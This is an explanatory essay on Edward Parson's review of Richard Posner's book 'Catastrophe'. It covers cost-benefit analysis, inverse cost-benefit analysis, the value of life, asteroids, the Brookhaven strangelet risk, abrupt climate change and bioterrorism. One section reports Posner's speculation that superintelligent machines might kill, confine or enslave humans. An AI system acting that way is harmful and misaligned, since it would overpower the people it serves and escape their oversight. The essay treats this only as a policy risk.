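# Edward Parson's review of Richard Posner's "Catastrophe": cost-benefit analysis, precaution and institutions for extreme risks

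## Posner's book, Parson's review and the risks they cover

*Catastrophe: Risk and Response* is a 2004 book by Richard Posner about disasters that could end civilization and how governments should decide what to do to prevent them. Posner was then a federal appeals judge on the Seventh Circuit and taught law at the University of Chicago. He was a leading scholar of law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to explain and evaluate legal rules. In *Foreword*, the law professor Lawrence Lessig calls him the most prolific federal judge and academic in the history of American law.

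*The Big One*, Edward A. Parson's eighteen-page review of Posner's *Catastrophe*, appeared in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in March 2007. Parson was a scholar of environmental law and policy at the University of Michigan and later moved to UCLA. He agreed with Posner that civilization-ending risks get too little attention, but disagreed that cost-benefit analysis, Posner's proposed method, works as a common way of judging them. He also harshly criticized the execution, calling the book "a mess of facts and ideas", though he found a few paragraphs of sharp argument every ten pages or so.

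Cost-benefit analysis compares the costs and benefits of a choice in money. When outcomes are uncertain, it uses the expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose a flood would do $300 million of damage to a town and has a one in 300 chance of happening in any given year. The expected loss is $1 million a year. (The probability matches an Army Corps of Engineers estimate of 0.33% a year for the flooding of New Orleans, which Posner (2008) cites in *Public policy towards catastrophe*.) If a levee costing $20 million today would remove the danger for fifty years, the savings would add up to $50 million. But a dollar today is worth more than a dollar decades from now, because it can earn a return in the meantime, so the analyst discounts each future saving at a yearly rate to get its present value. The town should build the levee if the rate is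 3%, which Posner often uses, because the savings are then worth about $26 million today, but not if the rate is 5%, because they are then worth only about $18 million.

The same arithmetic can rule out measures that would certainly save lives. Moving people away from coasts would protect them from tsunamis better than sirens do. But Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, compares the yearly cost of protection with the yearly expected loss and argues that relocation would probably cost more than it is worth, except in the most vulnerable or least valuable areas. The calculation works the same way for a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of losing six billion lives, which makes it attractive as a single method for everything from floods to the end of the world.

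### The four risks

Posner sorts catastrophes into four categories: natural events, scientific accidents, unintended effects of productive activity, and deliberate harm. He excludes most of the candidates, some because they are too far in the future and others, including earthquakes, volcanoes, natural pandemics and biodiversity loss, because he thinks they are too small. Stone (2005), in *Anti-Prognostication*, a note on the book in the *University of Miami Law Review*, reports his reasoning on pandemics: a germ that kills its host quickly has fewer chances to spread, so natural selection favors limited lethality. Four risks remain, one in each category.

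The natural event is an asteroid impact. A body about 10 kilometers across strikes the Earth every 50 to 100 million years, and the fire, shock wave, tsunamis and several years of blocked sunlight would kill most or all people. One- to two-kilometer objects strike every 100,000 to one million years and could destroy an area the size of France. Astronomers can track the objects and study impact craters on the Earth and Moon, so Parson regards asteroids as the only one of the four risks whose distribution of harms can be estimated objectively.

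The scientific accident is the strangelet scenario. Physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island collide heavy nuclei in a particle accelerator, which can produce strange quarks, which are absent from ordinary nuclei. If a particle containing strange quarks (a strangelet) were stable and negatively charged, it would attract a nearby nucleus and fuse with it to form a bigger strangelet. If that strangelet were also stable and negatively charged, the process would continue until the Earth became a hyperdense sphere roughly 100 meters across. Most experts consider this chain of events vanishingly unlikely, but its probability is hard to estimate. Upper bounds in the Brookhaven risk assessment ranged from one in 50,000 to one in 500 billion per year, depending on the assumptions used.

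Climate change is an example of a risk that productive activity creates unintentionally. Burning fossil fuels adds heat-trapping carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, and the standard projections of the time put warming by 2100 at 1.4 to 5.8°C. Posner thinks that even warming in this range does not justify the cost of stopping it. Parson plainly disagrees, pointing out that the top of the range is about as large as the difference between an ice age and today's climate. Posner worries about abrupt changes: the loss of ice sheets that would raise the sea by five meters or more, a shutdown of the Atlantic circulation that keeps western Europe mild, a release of naturally stored greenhouse gases that leads to runaway warming, or a change in the atmosphere's reflectivity that freezes the oceans from the poles to the tropics.

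Posner's example of deliberate harm is bioterrorism. Natural selection gives some protection against germs that kill everyone they infect, but not against someone deliberately making one. An attacker could in principle genetically modify an existing virus to combine high mortality, airborne spread and a long infectious incubation period. With no vaccine or treatment, such a virus might kill most people on Earth. It is not publicly known how hard this would be. Parson grants that the difficulties may be severe, but notes that dozens of countries have suitable laboratories.

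### Four claims and a split verdict

Parson draws four general claims from this. First, these risks are likely enough to deserve serious examination, and some of them are growing. Second, they get less attention than their severity warrants, partly because psychological, cultural and social factors make it hard to think clearly about them. Third, a simple framework based on cost-benefit analysis can handle them, even when the probabilities can only be given as wide bounds or barely informed guesses. Fourth, applying this framework suggests that society should be doing substantially more about them.

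Parson finds Posner persuasive that the risks are real, that they are neglected and that more should be done about them. In a 2005 talk, summarized in RFF's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005), Posner attributed the neglect partly to an "imagination cost". Such hazards are too weird for most people to take seriously until they have seen something like them. The book adds other causes, including that the public has stopped listening after hearing too many false predictions of doom.

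Parson rejects the claim about the framework. He describes Posner's version as "a sketch so rough as to be nearly useless" and complains that Posner applies it unevenly. Posner tries only one part of it on all four risks, a rule of thumb that compares what society spends on a risk with the loss it would cause. At best, this rule shows that spending should rise, but not by how much or what the money should buy.

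Parson rejects Posner's framework but keeps his conclusion that more should be done, which is odd because Posner derives the conclusion from the framework. Parson keeps it because he thinks separate arguments, specific to each risk, support it. For asteroids, the cost-benefit arithmetic does justify doing more. For bioterrorism, Posner drops the arithmetic when he gets to remedies and argues directly about liberty and security. Parson thinks he is right to switch, given how little the risks have in common beyond their worst cases. But because Posner repeatedly sets his method aside, he has not shown that it works as a common method for these risks. This seems the most damaging observation in the review, since it does not depend on disputing any of Posner's numbers, though it leaves open whether a more patient analyst could have done better.

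Other reviewers divided the book in much the same way. In *The Accidental Environmentalist*, the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling (2005) thought it could be split into a very fine book on catastrophic risks and the limits of the usual methods, and a disappointing one that clings to those methods. Stone was kinder to the economics. He argues that without cost-benefit analysis, it is hard to see that asteroid defense is worth paying for at all. His point is fair, but asteroids are the one risk for which Parson barely objects to the method.

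### What counts as a catastrophe

Posner defines a catastrophic risk strictly, as one whose worst case could end advanced civilization, humanity or life on Earth. The events he then prices are much more mixed. For the collider, he considers the destruction of the planet; for asteroids, both human extinction and a smaller strike that kills 1.5 billion people; for bioterrorism, an attack that kills 100 million Americans; and for abrupt climate change, a permanent 20% loss of output. Parson wonders how a loss that small passed the initial screening. His doubt is reasonable, because an economy growing at 2% a year would make up a fall of one fifth in about eleven years. Output would stay permanently below what it would otherwise have been, but this loss falls far short of ending civilization.

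Parson would draw the line at the destruction of advanced civilization, "not the extermination of the remaining hungry bands". He offers this as a personal view, without arguing for it. Whether he is right probably depends on how much future people count. A collapse that kills nearly everyone is almost as bad as extinction for someone who cares only about people alive at the time, but anyone who gives weight to later generations will want to know whether the survivors can rebuild. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), who counts Posner's book among three serious ones on existential risk, worries about the complete and irreversible destruction of humanity's future, and a collapse followed by recovery would fall short of that.

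Parson first concludes that, by his own standard, climate change should not be on the list. The events that climate scientists usually call abrupt or catastrophic, such as droughts lasting several decades, could impoverish many people without ending advanced civilization. He then partly reverses this conclusion. Posner includes asteroids and colliders at extremely small probabilities, and it is hard to rule out a frozen or boiling Earth at probabilities that small. Parson also suspects that climate scientists avoid discussing extremes in public because it harms them professionally when governments are making real decisions on their advice. He suggests that a climate scientist asked over a beer would say that the extreme is there but is not the part of the distribution that matters most.

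That imagined answer contains a deeper objection to sorting risks by their worst cases. Cost-benefit analysis weighs consequences by their probability, and the largest share of the expected loss may come from mid-sized disasters. Parson says this of climate change and bioterrorism, but from the numbers in his review it seems to hold for asteroids as well. A strike that kills six billion people once in 50 to 100 million years comes to between 60 and 120 expected deaths a year. Posner's smaller strike, with 1.5 billion deaths and a probability of one in 250,000 per year, comes to 6,000. For the larger strike to matter as much, human extinction would have to be 50 to 100 times as bad as the deaths it involves. Some people believe it is, because of all the lives that would never begin, but Posner's own adjustment for future lives is only a doubling.

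### Superintelligent machines and risks still to come

Machines more intelligent than people are among the dangers that Posner discusses but leaves out of his calculations. In *Risky Business*, a review for the magazine *Slate*, the legal scholar Jeffrey Rosen (2004) quotes Posner's warning that superintelligent robots "may kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us". Stone reports that Posner compares robots with genetically modified salmon, which may outcompete native salmon if they escape into the wild; artificially intelligent robots might one day do the same to humans. Posner also points out that IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Because chess is modeled on war, he argues, robots several generations from now might defeat any nation. He admits that the analogy is imperfect, since chess has a limited number of moves and no shortage of resources.

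Posner is reassured that the obstacle to a computer with the abilities of a human brain is software rather than hardware. Stone was unconvinced even in 2005. He cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected computers capable of reasoning by 2030 or 2040, and thought Posner might be overestimating how difficult the programming would be. The software argument affects only when such machines might arrive and gives no reason to expect them to be harmless. Nor does Posner treat their distance as a reason to do nothing. In *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, his chapter on remedies, he writes that the danger will be greater several decades from now, which leaves time to prepare, but that "we must begin."

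Parson reports that Posner dismisses some risks, including self-replicating nanomachines and "super-intelligent machines attacking or enslaving humans", because they would need decades of scientific advance to become real threats. Parson does not dispute this judgment, and his only other reference to AI risk is a joke about Posner's fondness for *The Matrix*, a film in which machines have enslaved humanity. The investor and blogger Peter (2005), in a piece also titled *Catastrophe*, was disappointed that Posner gave the risks of AI so little attention, and guessed that a lawyer and economist had little to offer on what looked more like an engineering problem.

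Parson expects the list to grow. He writes that asteroids may be the only natural hazard on this scale for a few billion years. The other three risks all come in some way from the advance of science and its uses, and he thinks this advance will probably produce more dangers of each kind, from laboratory accidents and environmental damage to weapons for people who want to do large-scale harm. He thinks some of these may appear within a few years. He therefore considers guidance on how to think about such risks urgent, but does not believe Posner has supplied it.

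## Inverse cost-benefit analysis and the value of a life

Posner applies a rule of thumb he calls inverse cost-benefit analysis to all four risks. Its appeal is that it doesn't require knowing exactly how likely a catastrophe is. Posner divides what society already spends each year against a risk (E) by the loss the catastrophe would cause (L). The result is the yearly probability at which the expected loss would equal the spending. If the best estimate of the true probability (P) is much higher than that, society should spend more.

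Posner imagines a bioterrorist attack that kills 100 million Americans. He values each life at $7 million, which comes to $700 trillion, and adds $300 trillion for other harm, for a total of $1 quadrillion. According to Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, a report on his 2005 talk, the federal government was spending $2 billion a year on research to avoid such an attack. Dividing $2 billion by $1 quadrillion gives one in 500,000. Posner never estimates how likely the attack is, because he only has to believe, as he does, that it is much likelier than one in 500,000 per year.

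### The rule's origin in negligence law

Parson identifies the rule as a variant of a famous test from a case about a sunken barge, the *Anna C*. In January 1944 the barge broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor, shortly after men from a tug had adjusted its lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge's hull. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon and nobody noticed the leak. The barge sank with a cargo of flour, and the court had to decide whether its owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended.

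Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the injury it would then cause (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L. A storm or a crowded harbor raises the danger, but attendants have to go ashore sometimes. Hand concluded that this owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight.

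Dividing both sides of Hand's inequality by L gives Posner's comparison, in which a precaution is worth taking if B/L is less than P. But Hand's B is the cost of a particular precaution that the owner had failed to take, while Posner's E is money that society is already spending, and he has no particular extra precaution in mind. Whether to spend another million dollars depends on how much that million would reduce the risk, which can't be determined from the ratio of existing spending to the loss.

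Posner knew this. As Parson points out, he wrote in 1972 that Hand's test leads people to take the right amount of care if it compares the *extra* cost of a precaution with the *extra* harm it prevents. Hand's opinion is ambiguous on whether he meant extra or total amounts, but Posner's rule for catastrophes clearly uses totals.

### When the rule gives the right answer

The problem is easiest to see by working out how much society should spend. Its total yearly cost is the spending plus the expected loss that remains, E + P(E)L, where P(E) is the probability at a given level of spending. This total is lowest when one more dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar:

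−P′(E)L = 1

Parson supposes that the probability falls with spending according to P(E) = kE⁻ᵃ. The constant k sets the size of the risk, and a measures how well spending works: an extra 1% of spending cuts the probability by about a percent of its value, so by about half a percent if a is 0.5. Differentiating gives −P′(E) = akE⁻ᵃ⁻¹, which is the same as aP/E. Substituting this into the condition above gives:

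E/L = aP

Posner's rule compares E/L with P, so it is exact only if a = 1.

Suppose a is 0.5, the disaster would cost $100 billion, and spending $50 million a year keeps its annual probability at one in 1,000. The expected loss is then $100 million a year. Spending is half of that, as the formula requires, and the total cost of $150 million is the minimum. By Posner's rule, however, spending looks too low, because E/L is only one in 2,000. Someone who kept raising the budget until E/L equaled P would stop at about $79 million, with $79 million of expected loss remaining. The budget would be more than 50% too large, but the total cost would be only about 6% above the minimum. For moderate values of a, then, the mistake adds fairly little to the total cost.

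Expected loss can be a much worse guide to spending at the extremes. If no available measure reduces a risk, society should spend nothing on it, however terrible it is. If a small sum would eliminate the risk, society should spend only that sum, even though the original expected loss is far larger. Parson complains that Posner gives a single probability for each risk without considering how much existing efforts have already lowered it or how much further efforts would.

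Parson nevertheless tolerates the rule for comparing orders of magnitude, which is all Posner claims to do with it. This seems right, because if P is thousands of times higher than E/L, present spending can be optimal only if more spending would have almost no effect.

### The numbers for the four risks

The table shows the ratios that follow from Posner's figures, with Parson's corrections for climate change. (Parson rounds the asteroid ratios to one in 100 million and one in 800 million.)

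| Catastrophe | Yearly spending | Loss | Implied yearly probability | Estimated yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid, human extinction | $4 million | $600 trillion | 1 in 150 million | 1 in 50 million to 1 in 100 million |
| Asteroid, 1.5 billion deaths | $4 million | $3 quadrillion | 1 in 750 million | 1 in 250,000 |
| Strangelet scenario | $1 million (Parson's high assumption; Posner's figure is zero) | $600 trillion | 1 in 600 million | 1 in 10 million (Posner's figure) |
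| Abrupt climate change, Posner's inputs | $1.7 billion | $66.6 trillion | 1 in 39,000 (1 in 388,000 in the book) | No figure from Posner |
| Abrupt climate change, Parson's corrections | About $5 billion | Less than $66.6 trillion | About 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Bioterrorism, 100 million deaths | $2 billion | $1 quadrillion | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 (Parson's guess) |

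For the asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people, the estimated probability is about 3,000 times the implied one. For present spending to be right, a would have to be about 1/3,000, so doubling the budget would cut the probability by only about 0.02%. That is very hard to believe when the money pays for telescopes that could give years of warning. Parson's technical objection is correct, but it does not justify a $4 million budget.

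The strangelet row shows a different weakness. Posner puts spending at zero, so the implied probability is also zero. Any risk that is not impossible then seems to justify more spending. Parson thinks zero is somewhat unfair, since the laboratories at least paid for risk assessments. Assuming $1 million a year still leaves a gap of 60 to one, but that figure is of little help because the only evident way to reduce the risk is to stop or restrict the research.

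The climate row changes most when checked. Posner takes a permanent loss of 20% of American output, about $2 trillion a year at the time, and discounts it at 3%, which gives about $67 trillion. Dividing $1.7 billion by this gives one in 39,000, but the book gives one in 388,000, a tenfold arithmetic error. Posner also counts only the roughly $2 billion that the United States spent on climate science, leaving out about $3 billion for technology, and values the catastrophe as if it happened immediately. Delaying it by a few decades lowers its present value and so raises the implied probability. With the extra spending and the delay, Parson arrives at about one in 10,000.

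These corrections matter because Posner has no estimate of his own. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, quotes him as saying that "no probabilities can be attached" to the catastrophic warming scenarios. Posner's argument therefore works only if the implied probability is obviously too low. One in 388,000 is lower than anything in Parson's range, so more spending would be justified even on the most optimistic estimate. One in 10,000 is in the middle of the range, and Parson concludes that spending might be about right, or might need to be up to ten times higher on the most cautious assumptions, "if spending is the way to solve the problem". Posner's own remedy is mainly a tax on emissions, which would barely appear in a comparison of government budgets.

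Parson's correction is not very robust either, because both men's figures assume an economy that never grows. If output grew by 2% a year, the permanent loss would be worth $200 trillion rather than $67 trillion. Even with the full $5 billion of spending and a thirty-year delay, the implied probability would be about one in 30,000, close to Posner's figure with the arithmetic slip corrected. The rule works only when the implied probability is far from the estimates, and neither one in 10,000 nor one in 30,000 is far enough.

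For bioterrorism, the gap is at least 50 to one on Parson's numbers, but he says that he is guessing and that no well-founded estimates exist. Reason instead disputes the spending figure, objecting that intelligence work, military operations and ordinary medical research also protect people from such an attack. It guesses that including them would raise the implied probability to between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. That is well inside Parson's range, so the case for more spending would no longer be clear. But it also requires counting $100 billion to $1 trillion a year as protection against bioterrorism, and the upper figure is more than the entire American defense budget of the time. The objection is sound in principle, and Parson makes the same kind of correction for climate technology, but these numbers seem much too high.

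### Posner's discount on small risks

Most of the losses in the table depend on a price for human lives. Economists usually use the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people pay to avoid small risks of death, or what employers pay them to accept such risks. Sunstein gives the example of workers who earn an extra $600 a year for facing a one in 10,000 risk. Ten thousand such workers would together earn an extra $6 million, and on average one would die, so the value of a statistical life is $6 million. At the time, the Environmental Protection Agency used about $6.1 million. The figure is scaled up from the price of small risks, and Sunstein stresses that it does not mean anyone would accept death for $6 million.

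Posner accepts the usual estimates of the value of a life, which are a few million dollars for people in rich countries. But when the probability of death is below one in a million, he cuts that value about a hundredfold, to $50,000. Parson calls this Posner's strangest proposal. People pay less to avoid smaller risks, but the standard method already accounts for that. At $5 million a life, someone would pay $5 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk and 50 cents to avoid a risk one tenth as large. Under Posner's cut, the same person would pay half a cent to avoid the smaller risk.

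Posner gives three reasons for the cut, and Parson finds none of them remotely persuasive. One is that studies of people's actual choices do not cover such small risks. Parson replies that these studies could hardly cover them, since the sums would be a few dollars or less, and that missing evidence is no reason to think the value is lower. Posner also argues that people tend to ignore very small risks. But he admits a few paragraphs later that people often overestimate small risks that are unfamiliar, uncontrollable or dreaded, a description that fits most of the catastrophes in his book.

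Posner's remaining argument is an analogy with large risks, where the price people put on a risk stops being proportional to its size. Someone facing a high chance of death cannot pay more than they own to avoid it, and may refuse any sum to accept it. Posner suggests that something similar might happen with tiny risks. Parson answers that consistent models of people's preferences do produce this effect for large risks, but give a constant value of life once the risk falls below about one in 1,000. They don't support a second change at one in a million.

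The cut also makes the value of avoiding a risk depend on how someone describes it. At $5 million a life, avoiding a two-in-a-million risk is worth $10. If the same risk is split into four equal parts, each below Posner's threshold, avoiding all four is worth only 10 cents. The choice of period matters too, because a yearly risk of one in 50 million is below the threshold, but over a century it adds up to about one in 500,000, which is above it.

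Posner's asteroid figures show that the method can give strange results. For human extinction, he counts six billion deaths, doubles them to allow for future lives and multiplies by $50,000, which gives $600 trillion. For a smaller strike, he counts 1.5 billion deaths at $2 million each, an average lowered to allow for poorer countries, and gets $3 quadrillion. Extinction therefore costs one fifth as much as a strike that kills a quarter of the world's population. If both calculations used $2 million a life, extinction would cost $24 quadrillion, eight times as much as the smaller strike.

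Even the choice of which strike gets the reduced value is questionable. Posner uses the full value for the smaller strike because its probability, one in 250,000, is above his threshold. But since it would kill only a quarter of humanity, each person's yearly risk of dying in it is one in a million, exactly at the threshold. A slightly lower estimate would cut the loss from $3 quadrillion to $75 trillion. (The estimated probability would still be 75 times higher than the implied one, so the case for spending more would survive.)

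Posner does not apply the cut consistently either. Another article in Reason reports a quick calculation in which he assumes that an American would pay $70 a year to avoid a one in 100,000 risk of death. He scales this down to $3.50 for the one in two million risk of being killed by an asteroid, then multiplies by 280 million Americans to get about $1 billion a year for planetary defense. At the reduced value of $50,000 a life, each American would pay two and a half cents, for a total of $7 million. NASA's $4 million budget for this work would look far too small compared with $1 billion, but not far off compared with $7 million.

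In Posner's defense, Sunstein notes that Posner calls $50,000 a life a conservative assumption and accepts that higher values would be reasonable. Parson also grants that Posner uses it only as a lower bound, for the two least likely catastrophes. If spending is too low at $50,000 a life, it is also too low at any higher value. But a lower bound cannot show that spending is high enough. At $50,000 a life, NASA's budget looks about right for the extinction asteroid. At $2 million, the implied probability falls to one in six billion, and the budget looks far too small.

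Posner's doubling to account for future lives is just as arbitrary, and a cost-benefit case for preventing catastrophes does not need it. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* uses standard cost-benefit analysis to argue that the US government should spend more on prevention. It proposes funding projects that mainly help later generations, such as refuges from which civilization could recover, when people alive today are willing to pay for them.

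### Why asteroids suit the method best

With or without these adjustments, the smaller asteroid strike has an expected loss of $12 billion a year. Posner complained in Project Syndicate's *Coping with Catastrophic Risks* that NASA was spending only $4 million of its budget of more than $10 billion on mapping large asteroids that come dangerously close. Insurance Journal (2017) made the same comparison when spending had reached $50 million and still found the spending much too low.

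Parson finds the argument for greater effort persuasive in the case of asteroids. Astronomers can estimate how often asteroids strike, so the probability is not a guess. Governments can buy the remedy, which makes E a sensible measure of effort, and nobody has to give up any liberty or abandon a field of research. There remain the technical problem of finding effective and cheap measures and the political problem of paying for something that protects every country whether it contributes or not. Setting a budget would still require comparing the cost and effect of particular telescopes and deflection systems.

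Governments have since funded some of both. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) lists $304.2 million for planetary defense, about 76 times Posner's figure before adjusting for inflation. Most of it, $266.3 million, is for NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope. The Space Review puts the mission's cost at $1.2 billion and its latest launch date at June 2028. The telescope should help NASA find at least 90% of near-Earth objects 140 meters across or larger, a goal Congress set about two decades ago.

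The telescope has so far avoided the cuts to other space science. The House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026) describes a proposal to cut NASA's science budget by 46% in fiscal 2027, but The Planetary Society's *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* lists NEO Surveyor among the missions that keep their funding. The American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026) reports that a congressional committee set aside $283.7 million for the telescope.

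Parson wrote in 2007 that nobody was doing anything about deflection. That changed in September 2022, when NASA tested it by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 meters across that orbits a larger one. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit by about half an hour, which showed that a collision can measurably change an asteroid's path. But a two-kilometer asteroid has roughly 2,000 times the volume of Dimorphos, so deflecting one would be much harder.

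Dividing $304 million by Posner's $3 quadrillion gives an implied probability of about one in 10 million, still 40 times lower than one in 250,000. But one in 250,000 is the long-run rate of such impacts, and every large asteroid that astronomers track and find to be harmless lowers the risk for the coming decades, so the gap does not show that spending should rise again by a similar factor. Parson reported that by May 2006 astronomers had cataloged 159 of an estimated 200 to 250 kilometer-sized asteroids on potentially hazardous orbits. If surveys ruled out 19 of every 20, the remaining probability would be about one in five million, only twice the implied one. The rule would then give no clear reason to spend more on large asteroids, because earlier spending had already reduced the risk. The asteroids that NEO Surveyor targets need a separate calculation, since those of around 100 meters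 strike every few thousand years and destroy an area the size of a large city.

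## Precaution and the limits of cost-benefit analysis

The main rival to cost-benefit analysis for uncertain dangers is the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious threat before science has proved it. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, says that where damage could be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, published by the Cato Institute, Sunstein accepts this weak form, since people sensibly buy smoke detectors and wear seat belts to guard against unlikely dangers. He objects to the strong form, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment. Almost everything carries some such risk, including regulation itself, so the strong form can forbid every option.

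Posner finds the precautionary principle "too squishy" and proposes a modest version, in which further material gains seldom justify added catastrophic risk once a society is rich. He argues, partly on psychological grounds, that extra consumption then adds little to welfare. Studies find only a weak link between a person's wealth and happiness. As incomes rise, people also spend more on status goods, whose value lies in having more than the neighbors, so when everyone buys a bigger house, nobody gains status. People also dislike gambling with a healthy lifespan, even for the chance of a much longer one.

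Parson thinks this may well be right but finds it barely less vague than the original. Posner never defines it precisely or makes clear when he is using it, and it works more as a bias in estimating costs and benefits than as a method. The criticism is fair, because applying the principle requires knowing how much extra consumption makes up for, say, a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, and Posner doesn't say. His reasons for the principle are also hard to reconcile with his hundredfold cut in the value of a life for very small risks. If money does little for rich people, they should be willing to give up more of it for safety, which raises the monetary value of a life.

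### The Brookhaven collider

Posner estimates the benefits of the Brookhaven collider at $250 million a year, or about $2.1 billion over ten years when discounted at 3%. The collider's cost has a present value of $1.7 billion, which leaves a gain of about $400 million. He then includes the risk that the collider destroys the Earth. He values that loss at $600 trillion, using the reduced value of a life, and assumes its probability is one in 10 million per year. The expected loss is $60 million a year, or about $500 million over the ten years, which turns the gain into a loss of about $100 million.

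Parson shows how easily the answer changes. If the benefits are $200 million a year, the collider barely breaks even before anyone considers the danger, and Posner himself suspects that they may be close to zero or negative. Someone else might defend $1 billion a year. The probability is even less certain. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, put its upper bound at one in 500 million per year, which cuts the expected loss to about $10 million. The collider is then worth building if its benefits exceed about $200 million a year. (Parson gives $190 million, but his own assumptions imply the higher figure.)

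The table extends the calculation, keeping Posner's $250 million of benefits and changing only the probability and the value of a life.

| Yearly probability of catastrophe | Expected loss at $50,000 a life | Net result | Expected loss at $2 million a life | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 million | $1 billion | Loss of $600 million | $41 billion | Loss of about $41 billion |
| 1 in 10 million (Posner) | $500 million | Loss of $100 million | $20 billion | Loss of about $20 billion |
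| 1 in 500 million (CERN) | $10 million | Gain of about $400 million | $400 million | About zero |
| 1 in 500 billion (lowest Brookhaven bound) | $10,000 | Gain of $400 million | $400,000 | Gain of $400 million |

Even these figures treat the probabilities as something they are not. The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, stresses that the laboratories' figures are upper bounds. The Brookhaven team reasoned from the survival of the Moon, which cosmic rays have struck for 4.5 billion years without turning it into strange matter. This shows that the risk is not above a certain level, given some assumptions about how strangelets behave, but not how far below that level it is. Posner picked a number between the two teams' bounds and used it as a probability, so his $500 million is really a rough ceiling on the expected loss. (By Kent's figures,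 the Brookhaven team lowered its middle bound from one in 500,000 to one in 5 million per year when it revised its paper. Parson has the two versions in the opposite order.)

Kent was not reassured by the bounds either. CERN's bound allows up to 120 expected deaths over a ten-year run, and the most cautious Brookhaven bound allows up to 60,000. The Brookhaven physicists dropped their claim that such bounds left "a comfortable margin of error" after he criticized it. He calculates that to meet the usual standards for radiation hazards, the risk would have to be at most about one in a million billion per year, even ignoring future lives. The lowest bound in the table is 2,000 times higher. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he adds that even a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake in the safety argument is alarmingly high when the Earth is at stake.

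The better evidence for safety is theoretical. Physicists have strong reasons to think that stable, negatively charged strangelets do not exist, and Kent accepts that most experts find these reasons convincing. When The Harvard Crimson asked the university's high-energy physicists whether Posner's calculations were accurate, they unanimously said no. But nobody has turned the theoretical case into a probability, so the strongest reason for running the collider is left out of the calculation.

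Several reviewers objected more generally to calculating with invented numbers. The sociologist Healy (2004), in *Invading the Moon*, was disturbed that Posner presents such methods as a serious way to make decisions while admitting that putting a price on extremely unlikely disasters is essentially arbitrary. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, in *Thinking about the indeterminate* (Issues in Science and Technology), asked how Posner could know that society does too little about some risks and too much about others without knowing how big they are. Posner's answer is inverse cost-benefit analysis, which works when current spending is too low at any plausible probability. It cannot help with the collider, where plausible probabilities fall both above and below the break-even point.

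Heinzerling drew a more radical conclusion, arguing in a passage quoted by the Center for Effective Government's *Cost-benefit has its limits* (2005) that Posner's doubts apply equally to radioactive waste, toxic chemicals and ordinary air pollution. This seems too sweeping, because regulators often have death rates and exposure data for ordinary pollution, while nobody has similar data for strangelets.

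The collider ran for much longer than the ten years in Posner's calculation. According to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A Smashing Success* (2026), its 25th and final run ended on February 6, 2026. The Earth's survival does little to test Posner's figure of one in 10 million per year, because at that risk the chance of 25 safe years was above 99.999%. Dunlop and Fischer (2026), in *The many lives of RHIC*, report that one of the two rings is being removed to make way for a successor that will collide electrons with ions. According to Physics Today's *a collider conversion*, the successor is expected to cost $2.8 billion and begin scientific work in the mid-2030s.

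### What kind of society to be

Parson's main argument is that cost-benefit analysis could not settle whether to run the collider, even with better numbers. The decision is about how much danger to accept for the sake of knowledge, which depends on what kind of society people want to live in and leave behind. Nobody can make this choice alone, because an accident would kill the research's opponents along with its supporters. Cost-benefit analysis relies on adding up what each individual would pay, and that sum does not represent the values in conflict. Parson thinks the same is true of bioterrorism, where security conflicts with liberty.

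Whether the collider raises such a large question depends on how one describes it. Parson asks whether giving up research over tiny risks would be mature restraint or a return to superstition. But he admits that the choice might be easy if it could be confined to this one case, and closing one machine on Long Island would not have ended physics. Climate policy, which he mostly leaves to cost-benefit analysis, also involves deep disagreements about what people owe to later generations. The distinction between spending money on safety and choosing a kind of society is therefore less clear than his argument requires.

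Everyone shares the risk from asteroids, just as everyone shares the risk from the collider. A town also has to decide together whether to build a levee. Since Parson accepts cost-benefit analysis for asteroids, the method cannot be ruled out just because a choice is collective.

The argument therefore depends on Parson's claim that individual willingness to pay is "utterly inadequate" for these values. He offers little support for it. He takes it as a "broad hint" that Posner does not even try to represent the choices this way, but he also complains throughout the review that Posner leaves undone much that a more careful analyst could do. Posner also did put a price on the collider's benefits, though not by asking people what they would pay.

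There are better reasons to believe the claim. Willingness to pay depends on wealth, so rich people's views on what risks everyone should run would count for more. People not yet born cannot pay anything, though they have the most to lose. And someone who thinks that exploring nature is a duty, or that it is blasphemy, has a view about what everyone should do. The amount this person would pay depends on their wealth and how strongly they hold the view, but not on whether the view is right.

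A defender of cost-benefit analysis can reply that society makes the trade-off whether or not anyone writes it down. If the risk were one in 10 million per year, the expected deaths from the collider would be 600 a year. Anyone who would run it anyway, but would spend heavily to save 600 people from floods, should be able to explain the difference. The arithmetic makes this inconsistency visible but doesn't show how to resolve it. According to Issues in Science and Technology, Posner takes much the same view, that economics should inform such decisions rather than dictate them, and need not express everything in money.

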